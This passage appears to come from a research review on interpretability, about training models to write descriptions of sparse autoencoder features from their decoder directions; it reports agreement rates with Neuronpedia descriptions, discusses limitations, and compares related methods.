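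| Model | Layer | Training pairs | Features that met the training standard | Features that met a stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 7 | 12,000 | 19.6 | 14.6 |
| 4B | 9 | 12,000 | 32.9 | 35.2 |
| 27B | 53 | 12,000 | 24.5 | 20.2 |
| 27B | 16 | 12,000 | 48.1 | 49.2 |
| 27B | 16 | 48,000 | 52.3 | 56.1 |

Larger models and earlier layers did better, but part of the difference may come from the features, since only the last two rows use the same SAE. The best model reached 80.5% on 200 features that met the stricter standard and were near the start of the SAE's list. This kind of SAE learns to rely on its early features first. Training on just 1,500 pairs gave 36.4% on the ordinary test features, compared with 1.6% for the untrained model.

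The skill carried over to another SAE on the same layer without further training, with 64.4% agreement. Meng and colleagues also connected the 27B model to features from the smaller models, using a simple learned mapping between their activations. This approach matched or slightly beat the 1B model's own version but did worse than the 4B model's.

Meng and colleagues point out that a description can agree with Neuronpedia's and still be wrong. Neuronpedia's descriptions came from the examples that activated each feature most strongly, so a model trained to imitate them can learn to be too narrow or too broad in the same ways. The test also covers only features whose Neuronpedia descriptions passed the filter. A feature with noisy activations would rarely qualify, so we don't know how likely it is to get a good description.

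The method avoids running a model over a large collection and prompting an explainer for every feature. It still depends on examples in training, because the model learned from descriptions that someone had written from examples. It also doesn't test the boundary. The decoder direction records what a feature adds to the model's activations, so two features that add nearly the same thing in different contexts would probably get similar descriptions. That would add to the problem that *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) is named for, in which one explanation fits many features.

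*SAEExplainer* also turns a feature's direction into a description. It is trained on real activations, which provide some evidence about the boundary, but it gets no activations for a new feature. For image networks, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) feeds in a blank white image, raises one feature, and has a language model describe the image.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) generates examples instead of taking them from a collection of texts. A trained model uses the weights that determine when a feature fires to write 64 texts for the explainer to read. This could help with features too rare to appear in a sample. But like all activating examples, these texts can't rule out a description that is too broad.

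A description generated from a feature's direction can also give the teacher another competing explanation to test. For one feature, Neuronpedia's description was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and Meng and colleagues' model wrote "forever". The strongest activation always fell on the word "forever", which fits both descriptions. Testing a sentence about eternal snow that doesn't contain "forever" would help decide between them.
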